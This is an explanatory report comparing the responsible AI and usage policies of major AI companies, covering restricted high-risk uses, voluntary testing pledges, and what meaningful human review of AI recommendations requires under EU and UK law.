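# Responsible AI policies in consumer AI products: human oversight, limits on high-risk uses, and testing before release

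## What a responsible AI policy contains and whom it binds

A responsible AI policy is the set of published documents in which a company describes how it will build, test, use and supervise its AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each spread theirs across principles, rules for customers, contracts, product help pages, test reports and pledges to governments, so a reader has to consult several documents to learn what a product may do and who is responsible for it. Some of these documents bind the company, more bind the customer, and a few bind nobody.

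### The documents in the set

The most general part of a responsible AI policy is a statement of principles. Microsoft has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Its engineers work from a longer internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which puts these principles into practice, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes a similar structure, with Google's AI Principles at the top. Below them are a framework for risks from more powerful future models, another for security and privacy, and policies on what the models may output and what people may not do with them.

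A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, sets rules for what people do with the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts: prohibitions that apply to everyone, conditions for high-risk uses, and extra guidelines for cases such as public chatbots and products for children. High-risk uses are those that can materially affect someone's health, rights, money, job, home, education or access to services. According to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on the site ConductAtlas, the current version dates from 12 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. The changelog below OpenAI's policy has fourteen entries since February 2021, so anyone who quotes the policy should give the version's date.

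Usage policies bind customers through a contract, usually the terms of service they accept when opening an account. Help pages apply the rules to a particular product. For example, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* describes prohibited uses of ChatGPT Agent, which acts on websites for users.

System cards describe the tests, known limits and safeguards of a model or product at its release. Google calls its version a model card and traces the format to a 2019 research paper by its own staff, which proposed fields for intended uses, out-of-scope uses, evaluation data and ethical considerations. System cards mostly record what the company did and contain little about what customers may do.

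The last group consists of pledges to governments and documents that companies write to comply with a law. The two can look alike. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that one of the company's safety frameworks serves as its compliance document for SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Both deal with severe risks from powerful models.

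Anthropic's index of legal terms lists thirteen documents, including separate terms for individuals, businesses and schools, a list of supported countries, and rules for using the company's logo. The usage policy is one of the thirteen, but the index does not include the system cards or the safety frameworks.

### Developer, operator and user

Most of these policies assign duties to roles, so the reader has to know who holds each one. For example, a small software firm might sell landlords an app for screening tenants. Applicants upload payslips and references, and the app sends these documents to a general-purpose AI model through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. The app then gives the landlord a ranked list of applicants. The company that made the model is the developer, the software firm is the operator, and the landlord is the user, while the applicants, who have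 the most to lose, hold none of these roles.

Companies use different terms for the parties their AI policies bind. Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and end users. Its usage policy, however, calls everyone who submits inputs a "user", including both the business that builds a product and the customer who uses it. OpenAI's business contract uses "Customer" and "End User". A rule that begins "users must" may therefore bind two parties without specifying which of them has to carry it out.

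The contract between developer and operator passes responsibility to the operator. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, which was replaced in January 2026, made the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what end users did through the customer's application. The customer alone had to judge whether the output was accurate and suitable. It could not permit end users to break OpenAI's policies, and it had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brought a claim related to the application. Under those terms, the screening firm was responsible to OpenAI for its landlords' conduct and would need its own contract with the landlords to pass that duty on to them.

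If the landlord skips the app and pastes the applications into her personal ChatGPT account, three OpenAI documents address the situation in different words. The usage policies forbid automating high-stakes actions in housing "without human review". The help page for ChatGPT Agent rules out automated housing decisions without human "involvement", which sounds like a weaker requirement. *Terms of Use* (2026), which covers individual accounts outside Europe, forbids using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on them. It includes housing decisions among its examples and makes no exception for human review. The landlord's contract therefore forbids her to rank applicants with ChatGPT even if she checks the ranking, though the usage policies alone would suggest that she could.

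The applicant has accepted none of these contracts, so any protection they give her depends on the developer enforcing its rules against the operator or the landlord. Housing and consumer law may also protect her.

### Promises by the company, rules for the customer

Responsible AI policies contain both promises the company has to keep, such as "We test our models before release", and rules the customer has to follow, such as "You may not automate this decision". OpenAI's usage policies include both. Under the words "We build with safety first", OpenAI writes that it monitors use, gives developers moderation tools and publishes what its systems can and cannot do. The list of things "you cannot use our services for" follows and is several times as long.

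Anthropic's policy goes further in the same direction. All fifteen headings in the part that applies to everyone begin with "Do Not". Anthropic's firmest commitment in the document is to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it detects any. Most of its other statements about itself describe what it does or keep its options open. For example, it "may" warn, throttle, suspend or terminate an account, and it "may" agree different restrictions with government customers.

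The contracts bind users more tightly than companies. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's Terms of Use agrees to follow its usage policies, and OpenAI may suspend or delete the account of a user who breaks them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make the user responsible for actions that Claude takes on her behalf. OpenAI provides its service "as is", without warranties, and caps its total liability at the greater of 100 dollars or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's cap is the greater of 100 dollars or six months of payments. A subscriber paying 20 dollars a month could recover at most 240 dollars from OpenAI and 120 from Anthropic, unless local law allows more.

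OpenAI's terms also contain an entire-agreement clause, which makes them, along with any additional terms for a specific service, the whole contract between the company and the user. A user who chose ChatGPT because of a statement about safety on the company's principles page will therefore find it hard to argue that the statement was part of her contract. She may have a better case under misleading-advertising law, which does not depend on the contract.

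Some promises do bind the developer. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI agreed not to use customers' content to improve its services without their explicit consent, to comply with its stated security measures, and to provide services that matched their documentation in all material respects. In its consumer terms, it promises users 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them. OpenAI does not promise in its Terms of Use to test a model before releasing it. Promises of that kind appear in the principles, the progress reports and the pledges to governments.

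### From principles to pledges

Companies began with principles. Microsoft drafted six in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, the year Google published its own. These principles were of little practical use to people outside the two companies. Microsoft developed its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and publicly released a revised version in 2022.

Usage policies developed separately, from the business of selling access to models. OpenAI began with "use case guidelines", and until October 2022 a firm like the tenant-screening company had to wait for OpenAI to review and approve its application. That November, OpenAI also stopped requiring operators to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. These changes made operators responsible for knowing the rules. Prior approval is again required in a few cases, such as national security uses and services that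 resell direct access to the models.

AI companies made their first joint promises about testing on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration secured pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

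The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments:

1. Red-team tests, in which people try to make the system misbehave, by the company's own staff and by outsiders. They are to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, the use of tools, self-copying, and bias.
2. Sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
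3. Protecting unreleased model weights, the files that hold a trained model, against theft by outsiders and insiders.
4. Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated sound and images.
6. Public reports on what each significant new model can do, its limits and suitable uses, and the safety tests the company ran.
7. Research on harm to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
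8. Building AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These commitments cover less than the announcements suggested. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", without limiting which systems. In the full text, the red-team commitment applies only to "major public releases of new models within scope", meaning generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. That would have excluded a smaller, cheaper model for a phone. It would also have excluded a new product built on an old model, such as an existing chatbot with a new web browser, although adding the browser may be riskier for consumers than switching to a more powerful model.

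The September companies signed a different scope clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* compares models with the most advanced one that the signing company itself had produced. That made sense for firms behind the frontier, which might never have built anything the July wording covered. Neither text specifies whether "current" means at the date of signing or at the date of each release. Nearly every large model of 2026 is in scope if it means the date of signing, but only a model that sets a new record is if it means the date of release. The July text's list of named models favours the date of signing.

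All the commitments were voluntary, and the tenant-screening firm signed none of them. The companies that did sign intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Neither text provides for an inspector or a penalty, so outsiders had to find out for themselves whether a company kept its commitments.

### Six questions for reading a clause

A policy clause, whether a promise or a rule, is useful only if someone can later tell whether it was kept. Readers can test a clause by asking who acts, what triggers the action, what the action is, what standard it must meet, what evidence it leaves, and what exceptions apply.

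The table applies them to two real clauses. The first is a principle Google describes as core to its approach, which is to pursue AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The second is Anthropic's rule for high-risk recommendations, applied here to rental applications.

| Question | Google's principle | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Google, with no role specified | Whoever uses the model to make the recommendation; a "qualified person" does the review |
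| On what trigger? | Any AI effort | The model recommends approving, denying or ranking an application |
| Doing what? | Pursuing the effort or, presumably, dropping it | Reviewing the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it; telling the applicant that AI was used |
| To what standard? | Benefits "substantially" greater than risks | A "meaningful" review by someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one |
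| Leaving what evidence? | None | The notice to the applicant, but no record of the review |
| With what exceptions? | None stated | Fixed formulas that leave the model no judgement; internal drafts and research; tailored government contracts |

Google's sentence fails nearly all of the questions. The word "overall" is the biggest problem because it lets a large benefit to many people outweigh a serious harm to a few, and the sentence gives no unit for comparing them. No outsider could show that Google had broken it. However, Google does not use the sentence as a rule. Google says its principles guide more specific launch requirements, and at least one of those does well on the questions. It requires any application that generates audio or video to include a robust means of marking where the content came from, such as Google's SynthID watermark. An outsider could check that by testing the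 product.

A company that wanted to turn the principle into a clause might write:

> Before the company releases a consumer AI product, or a change that lets it take a new kind of action, the product's launch reviewer lists the foreseeable harms and who would bear each one. The reviewer also sets a maximum failure rate for each harm before testing starts. The company does not release the product while any measured rate is above its maximum. On the day of release, it publishes the list, the maximums and the results in the system card. The head of safety may waive a maximum only in writing and for no more than 90 days, and the company publishes the waiver and the reasons for it the day it takes effect.

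The job titles and the 90 days are placeholders. The rewriting also has drawbacks. It no longer weighs benefits, so a very useful product that slightly exceeds one maximum has to wait or get a waiver. A list of harms drawn up in advance will miss some, and the old principle still covers those, which is a reason to keep it as a preamble. The company could also set its maximums so high that every product passes, since answering the six questions makes a clause checkable but not necessarily strict. But once the maximums are public, critics can at least point out which of them is too high.

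Anthropic's rule does much better but still has gaps. It drops the review for certain decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. Renting someone a flat is not on that list, so even accepting an applicant requires a reviewer. Yet if an app rejects everyone earning less than three times the rent and the model only reads the payslip, the app could fall outside the requirements altogether because it applies a fixed formula. A landlord and a rejected applicant could easily disagree about whether the model exercised judgement in reading the payslip, for example in deciding whether tips counted as income.

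The rule's weakest point is the lack of evidence that a person reviewed the model's output. Anthropic monitors the use of its models, but the app's traffic to the model would not show whether a landlord studied the ranking or just clicked on the first name. The rule also does not settle whether the software firm or the landlord must supply the reviewer, since both are "users". An operator can fix both problems in its own terms by requiring the landlord to name the reviewer and the app to store the date, the model's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any change.

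## Choosing which uses to restrict

A company that expects customers to do something risky with its AI can ban the use, allow it on conditions, or leave it to the law. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot) mix these options in their policies. They largely agree on which areas of life carry high stakes, but one company's rules can forbid a use that another's allow.

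### Banning, setting conditions, or leaving it to the law

A ban makes sense when no check would make the use acceptable. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, forbids altering a real person's image to undress them. Reviewing the image first would not protect that person. A ban still needs enforcement. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) reported in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that Grok users had made at least 20,000 sexualised images in the weeks after 25 December 2025, although the company had threatened to suspend people for doing so.

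Allowing a use only under certain conditions makes sense when the use helps many people but does serious damage if the model makes a mistake that a competent person would have caught. However, the company rarely sees whether the customer met the conditions.

Whether to ban a use or allow it with conditions is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic forbids using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, such as whom to arrest or what sentence to pass. It allows them to recommend the outcome of an asylum claim if a qualified person reviews the recommendation. A wrong asylum decision can lead to someone's death, so the size of the possible harm does not explain the difference.

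If a company leaves a use to the law, it doesn't have to write rules for every country, but people are protected only where a law exists. For example, OpenAI bans any use of its services for real-money gambling, while Anthropic restricts gambling only through its general rule against breaking the law. A licensed betting firm could therefore build a customer-service bot on Claude but, on a plain reading of OpenAI's rule, not on ChatGPT's models.

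### Four wordings for high-stakes uses

OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Its October 2025 wording had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new term also covers transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. This fits what AI agents now do. An agent that enters a wrong date on a visa application could lose the applicant her visa, even though it doesn't decide whether she gets one. The rule protects "a person", which includes the user, so someone who lets an agent submit her own visa application without reading it seems to break the rule.

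Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, is the oldest of the four texts. In high-risk domains, it bars automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights, unless they are under "human supervision". This is much narrower than OpenAI's rule because it covers only decisions, and only those that harm someone's rights. A person turned down for a flat has lost something important, but whether she had a right to it depends on local law. "Supervision" is also looser than "review", since a manager who looks at a system's monthly statistics could be said to supervise it. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

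SpaceXSI's list of prohibited uses includes "high-stakes automated decisions" about a person's safety, legal or material rights, or well-being, with no exception for human review. Because the item appears under the heading "Not complying with laws or regulations", it is unclear whether the rule bans all such decisions or only unlawful ones. The word "automated" might also mean that the rule doesn't cover decisions a person makes with Grok's help, which would make it similar to OpenAI's.

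Anthropic's requirements apply as soon as the model makes a recommendation, so they cover a use even if a human makes the final decision. Under the other three, having a human make that decision might exempt the use.

The areas themselves cause fewer problems. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of five companies in November 2025, these four and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found the examples of high-stakes situations "fairly unanimous". Only DeepSeek had no such rule. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI give examples, while Anthropic's list is closed. Suspending a trader from an online marketplace, for instance, can end her livelihood. This is hard to fit into any of Anthropic's areas, but OpenAI's open-ended wording could well include it. A closed list gives customers more certainty but misses harms that nobody thought of.

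### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic's current policy applies its requirements to recommendations in eleven areas.

| Area | Recommendations covered |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights or on a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing, including mental health conditions; starting, stopping or changing a treatment; interpreting symptoms or test results for these purposes |
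| Finance | Buying, selling or holding specific investments; advising someone on their own taxes or preparing their return |
| Credit | Approving, refusing, pricing, reducing or closing a loan or credit line; producing a credit score for such decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting and pricing; deciding claims and coverage; cancelling a policy |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking rental or purchase applications; ending a tenancy; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
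| Employment | Screening, hiring, promoting, evaluating, disciplining and dismissing; setting shifts, hours or pay |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading exams that decide admission, graduation or a licence, except multiple-choice tests; findings of misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Setting priority for triage or waiting lists; deciding who may receive or keep a treatment or service |
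| Public benefits and services | Deciding eligibility, amounts, suspension and termination |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

The legal, medical and finance entries cover advice to a person, and the rest mostly cover decisions about a person. In every area, someone qualified must first review the recommendation, and the person concerned must be told that AI produced it. These requirements also cover some ordinary uses. For example, a café owner who has Claude draw up next week's shifts for her staff must check the rota and tell them that she used AI.

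Six exclusions narrow the scheme:

- **General information.** An app can explain how statins work, but it enters the medical area when it tells a man with a particular cholesterol reading whether to take them.
- **Wellness content**, such as education on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise.
- **Explaining advice, a diagnosis or a decision that a qualified person has already given.** A patient can ask what her diagnosis means. If she then asks whether to halve the dose, the answer is a new recommendation.
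- **Internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis**, as long as they are not the final recommendation.
- **Carrying out a decision that a person has already made, or applying a fixed rule** in which the model exercises no judgement about the individual.
- **Business operations** that do not advise or decide about a specific person.

The exclusion for internal summaries leaves the largest gap. Suppose a manager has Claude condense 300 job applications to a paragraph each and then ranks them herself. Claude has not ranked anyone, so the manager can argue that the requirements do not apply. But if a summary leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the omission may rule that applicant out as surely as a low ranking would. The exclusion for fixed rules has a similar problem, because a formula can be unfair even when the model applies it perfectly.

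Anthropic also waives the review, where the law allows, for four kinds of decision that are "wholly favorable" to the person: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions do not qualify. An insurer that owes 1,000 dollars can use the model to approve the full payment without review, but a reviewer must check any decision to pay only 900. The exemption covers only the review, so the insurer must still tell the claimant that it used AI.

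Exempting decisions that wholly favour the person from human review is a sensible use of reviewers' time, since approving a claim rarely harms the claimant. The exemption works less well when people compete for the same thing. Accepting one tenant means rejecting the others, which may be why housing, jobs and university places are not exempt. Loans are not exempt either, and a borrower can be worse off for getting one. However, the exemption includes eligibility for healthcare programmes, some of which have limited places, so a decision that wholly favours one patient may push another down the waiting list.

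### How Anthropic's scheme changed

Anthropic introduced its requirements for high-risk uses in 2024 because, according to *Updating our Usage Policy*, some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. The June 2024 version covered seven broad categories: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published media content. It required professionals to review advice given to the public and decisions about individuals.

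Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) limited the requirements to cases where the model's output is "consumer-facing", and excluded dealings between businesses. That left it unclear whether the requirements still protected people like rental applicants. The landlord sees the ranking and the applicant does not, so the output is arguably not consumer-facing. However, the policy itself, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, still required review of subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers". A screening firm could therefore have cited the announcement to justify skipping a review that the policy appeared to require.

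The November 2026 version resolves this by basing coverage on whom a recommendation is about instead of who sees it. It now explicitly covers ranking a rental application, even if only businesses see the result. The previous version required disclosure when the output went directly to a consumer, and the new one also requires that the subject of a decision be told.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules, but for a firm that had relied on the 2025 announcement, this revision is a new obligation. Other changes loosened the rules. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that automatically published content is no longer on the high-risk list, so a news site can publish Claude's articles without the review that the old version required.

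### Equipment that can injure someone

The 2026 version also added rules for AI that controls hardware. Reviewing each instruction is impractical when a robot makes several movements a second, so Anthropic requires three protections instead. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state when that person steps in or when the connection to Claude fails. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on things like speed, force, temperature or dose, whatever the model's output.

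These rules apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and can move through spaces where people may be, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems, or run industrial processes where a fault could hurt people. They do not apply to plans or code that a qualified person reviews first, to monitoring alone, or to enclosed laboratory instruments that handle harmless materials.

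Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. A smart lamp is exempt, but a motorised garage door may not be, because the list of hazards includes doors that can strike or crush someone. A homeowner who has Claude close the door every night while she sleeps may therefore need to be awake to watch it. A company that sells home agents would do well to sort devices by the harm they could do to a person, because the "smart home" category includes both lamps and garage doors.

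### Four cases under four policies

The table applies the policies to four cases. In the second case, a volunteer on a health forum pastes a stranger's blood test results into a chatbot, with the stranger's permission, and posts the chatbot's diagnosis as a reply.

| Case | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord has the chatbot rank rental applicants, then chooses one | Usage policies: allowed if she reviews the ranking. Consumer terms: forbidden | Probably allowed, since she makes the decision | Unclear whether a ranking is an automated decision | Allowed if a qualified person reviews the ranking and the applicants learn that AI produced it |
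| A volunteer posts a diagnosis based on a stranger's test results | No clear answer; reading the reply first may count as review | No direct rule | No direct rule | Allowed only after review by a qualified person, with disclosure |
| An insurer's system approves a large claim in full, with no person involved | Forbidden | Allowed, since the decision is not detrimental | Forbidden on its plain wording | Allowed where the law permits, with disclosure |
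| A woman asks whether her stomach pain needs a doctor | Allowed | No rule against it | No rule against it | In the medical area, but with no clear answer on who would review |

The policies differ most on the insurance claim. OpenAI's rule covers actions that materially affect a person for better or worse, so a large payment needs human review just as a refusal does. Google's rule covers only harmful decisions. An insurer that moved its claims system from Gemini to ChatGPT's models would therefore have to add human review for large payments. The difference may disappear for small claims, because OpenAI's rule is limited to "high-stakes" actions, though it doesn't set an amount.

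The volunteer is easy to overlook because she is neither a business nor the patient. OpenAI requires a human reviewer but does not specify what the reviewer has to know. Only Anthropic requires someone who can judge whether the diagnosis is right. What counts as an adequate review is a separate problem.

For the landlord, most of the uncertainty comes from the word "decision". She is plainly deciding if she reads every application and uses the ranking as one opinion, but if she always offers the flat to the first name, the ranking effectively determines who gets it. Google's and SpaceXSI's rules give no way to tell these situations apart.

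### People asking for themselves

The case of the woman with stomach pain is by far the most common of the four, and the policies handle it worst.

OpenAI has recently clarified its position. Its October 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. It did not specify who counted as the provider. When a user asked ChatGPT about her symptoms, the chatbot gave the advice but the policy bound the user, so she could have breached it just by asking. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presented the rule as a way to shift liability from the company to its users.

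The current rule covers "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. The woman is doing neither, so she may ask. The rule does apply to a start-up that sells a symptom checker built on OpenAI's models, and the start-up also may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials.

Two parts of OpenAI's rule are vague. It does not define "appropriate involvement", which could mean that a doctor approves every answer or that a doctor helped design the tool and checks a sample of answers. Whether advice "requires a license" also depends on the place. Anyone in England may give general legal advice, but most American states restrict it to lawyers, so an app that advises on disputes between neighbours could comply with the rule in England and break it in Ohio.

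Anthropic's wording has a different problem, in that it doesn't make clear whether the requirements apply to people seeking advice for themselves. Its medical area includes interpreting someone's symptoms to decide how urgently they need care, and its definition of "users" includes individuals on the Claude app. Taken literally, the wording requires the woman to have a qualified person review Claude's answer before she reads it, which is unrealistic. The more reasonable reading is that the requirements bind people who deliver advice to others, because Anthropic writes of advice "delivered" to an individual who might rely on it. But none of the exclusions mentions people who ask on their own behalf, an omission that one more line in the list would fix.

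Under the rule, a company that builds a symptom checker on Claude would need a doctor to review each personal recommendation before the patient sees it, so patients couldn't get an instant reply. The company can hire doctors to do this or limit the chatbot to general information.

Investment questions raise the same issue under SpaceXSI's policy, which lists using the service "to provide or receive advice about securities" as an example of breaking financial regulations. A person who asks Grok whether to sell her shares is asking for such advice. The example appears under a rule about operating in a regulated industry, so it is probably not aimed at her, but a cautious reader could easily conclude that the question is forbidden.

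### The companies' own health products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, ten weeks after it published the broad version of the licensed-advice rule. At the launch, it reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI stated in its service terms that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and Davidson and colleagues found the product somewhat inconsistent with those terms.

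ChatGPT Health is consistent with OpenAI's usage policies on paper if it only informs people and never diagnoses them. That distinction is hard to maintain when someone describes her symptoms and asks what is wrong. The policies also bind only the people who use OpenAI's services, so a start-up that built a similar product with them would need a licensed professional. OpenAI's own product is not subject to that contractual rule, although medical and consumer law apply to both.

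Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. Davidson and colleagues described it as a strategic shift towards selling in a field that Anthropic treats with extra caution in its terms. This criticism is weaker than the one of OpenAI, because Anthropic's policy sets conditions on healthcare uses instead of banning them. One advertised use was reviewing prior authorisations, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. A hospital or insurer can use Claude for this and have qualified staff review the results.

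Since November, a treatment that a clinician has ordered can be approved without a reviewer, but refusing it still requires one. The exemption fits the product closely, and it is defensible because patients benefit from quick approvals. Still, a company that writes the rules for a market in which it sells should explain each exemption publicly. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it had clarified the requirements for areas such as health and finance.

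### How the legal lists compare

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) resembles these policies. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

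Article 22 has no list of areas, so it would cover the suspended marketplace trader whom Anthropic's list misses. Unlike Google's rule, it is not limited to harmful decisions. However, it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can argue that a human was involved. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, ranking tenants could be an automated decision if the landlord nearly always picks the top name.

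Annex III of the EU AI Act covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Act places duties on companies that make or use AI systems in these areas, including risk management and human oversight, but does not forbid the uses.

Annex III only partly matches the companies' lists. All four companies name housing, but Annex III has no entry for private renting, so the tenant-screening app could fall outside it. The annex includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling, and it has no entry for personal investment advice. Medical diagnosis is mostly absent because the Act covers medical devices through product-safety law. A company that copied Annex III into its usage policy would therefore leave out several protections that its competitors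 offer.

The Act is stricter than Anthropic about profiling. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the Act's high-risk category if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion for internal drafting. But the Act's exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects of them. A tool that summarises job applications and comments on each applicant's reliability would probably be high-risk under the Act, but its operator could still claim Anthropic's exclusion.

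Some American states have gone further on AI therapy. Illinois prohibits it unless a licensed professional provides the service, and Nevada and Utah have also banned or strictly regulated it, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. A national usage policy cannot replace checking local law, as Anthropic and OpenAI both make clear about their own policies.

### How far a ban should reach

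The best argument for broad bans is that the people at risk often have no say. A rental applicant does not choose the landlord's software, may never learn why she was rejected, and has no contract with the AI company. Bans are also easier to test than conditions, because an outsider can ask a chatbot to rank ten invented applicants and see whether it refuses. If reviewers tend to approve whatever the model recommends, requiring human review may protect people little better than no rule.

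The argument against broad bans is that they stop a great deal of harmless and useful work. Anthropic once prohibited all lobbying and campaign content, but relaxed the rule in 2025 after users complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Davidson and colleagues found that vague bans leave researchers guessing whether a borderline project is allowed. In health, the harm could be much greater. If chatbots stopped answering personal medical questions, some of the 230 million people who ask them would see a doctor, but others would wait, search the web or do nothing. Requiring professional review has nearly the same effect on a free product, because nobody is paying a professional to do it.

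A company can also ban a use in its policy but let the product keep helping with it. The company then has a defence if the help is wrong. This is the worst arrangement for users, who bear the risk of a mistake and may have broken the rules by asking.

These arguments support strict rules for decisions about other people and lighter ones for questions that people ask about themselves. The woman with stomach pain knows that she is talking to an AI, can ignore the answer, and can still call a doctor. The rental applicant can do none of this. A policy could make the distinction directly:

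> You may ask the product about your own health, money or legal position, and it may take your circumstances into account. If you use it to advise someone else or make a decision about them in the areas listed below, a qualified person must review the result first, and you must tell the person concerned that you used AI.

The clause needs some adjustment before use. It would require a father to find a doctor before acting on an answer about his daughter's fever, so it should apply the same rule to people in the user's care as to the user. Children who ask for themselves and adults in a crisis may be unable to judge or ignore an answer, so the product needs separate safeguards for them.

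## Making human review of advice and decisions work

Under the AI company's policy, a landlord, doctor or benefits officer who uses AI to advise or decide about someone else usually has to arrange human review. The review protects the applicant, patient or claimant only if the reviewer notices the AI's mistakes and doesn't add too many of her own. Regulators have set out in some detail what a reviewer needs to do this, but experiments suggest that meeting those requirements is often not enough, especially when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer.

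### What a reviewer needs

Anthropic makes the "qualified person" who reviews a recommendation responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the result. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

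To stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, a company has to show that a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Britain wrote this test into law in 2025. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

Two regulators have explained what they expect of human review. Britain's ICO lists five criteria in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on the subject as forthcoming. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives more practical detail. The final version followed in July 2025 and kept the main requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper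 on meaningful human intervention*.

| What the reviewer needs | Anthropic | AI Act, Article 14 | ICO draft | Dutch Data Protection Authority draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | Ability to understand the system's capacities and limits | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Skill to make the decision, and a general grasp of how the algorithm works |
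| Authority | To change the recommendation | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | To alter the decision | To overrule the algorithm without punishment |
| Time | Not covered | Not covered | Review before the decision applies, with no minimum length | Enough for the decision in question, with no fixed figure |
| Information beyond the AI's output | Not covered | Not covered | The data and factors behind the decision | All relevant facts, including ones the algorithm lacks |
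| Responsibility for the outcome | The reviewer | Not covered | The organisation keeps a record of the review | The organisation, not the reviewer alone |

The missing time requirement is the most serious gap, because a company can meet the other conditions and still give its reviewer hundreds of cases a day. The Dutch authority cites research on moderators at a large social network who typically had a few seconds to judge each post. The tenant-screening app would have a milder version of this problem. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so in two minutes a reviewer could read the app's summary of an applicant but not the applicant's payslips and references.

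Without those documents, a landlord can judge only whether the AI's output looks plausible. The Dutch authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags an unusually large amount as possible fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. A person who could see the original form would spot the mistake quickly. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer knows he was at the dentist.

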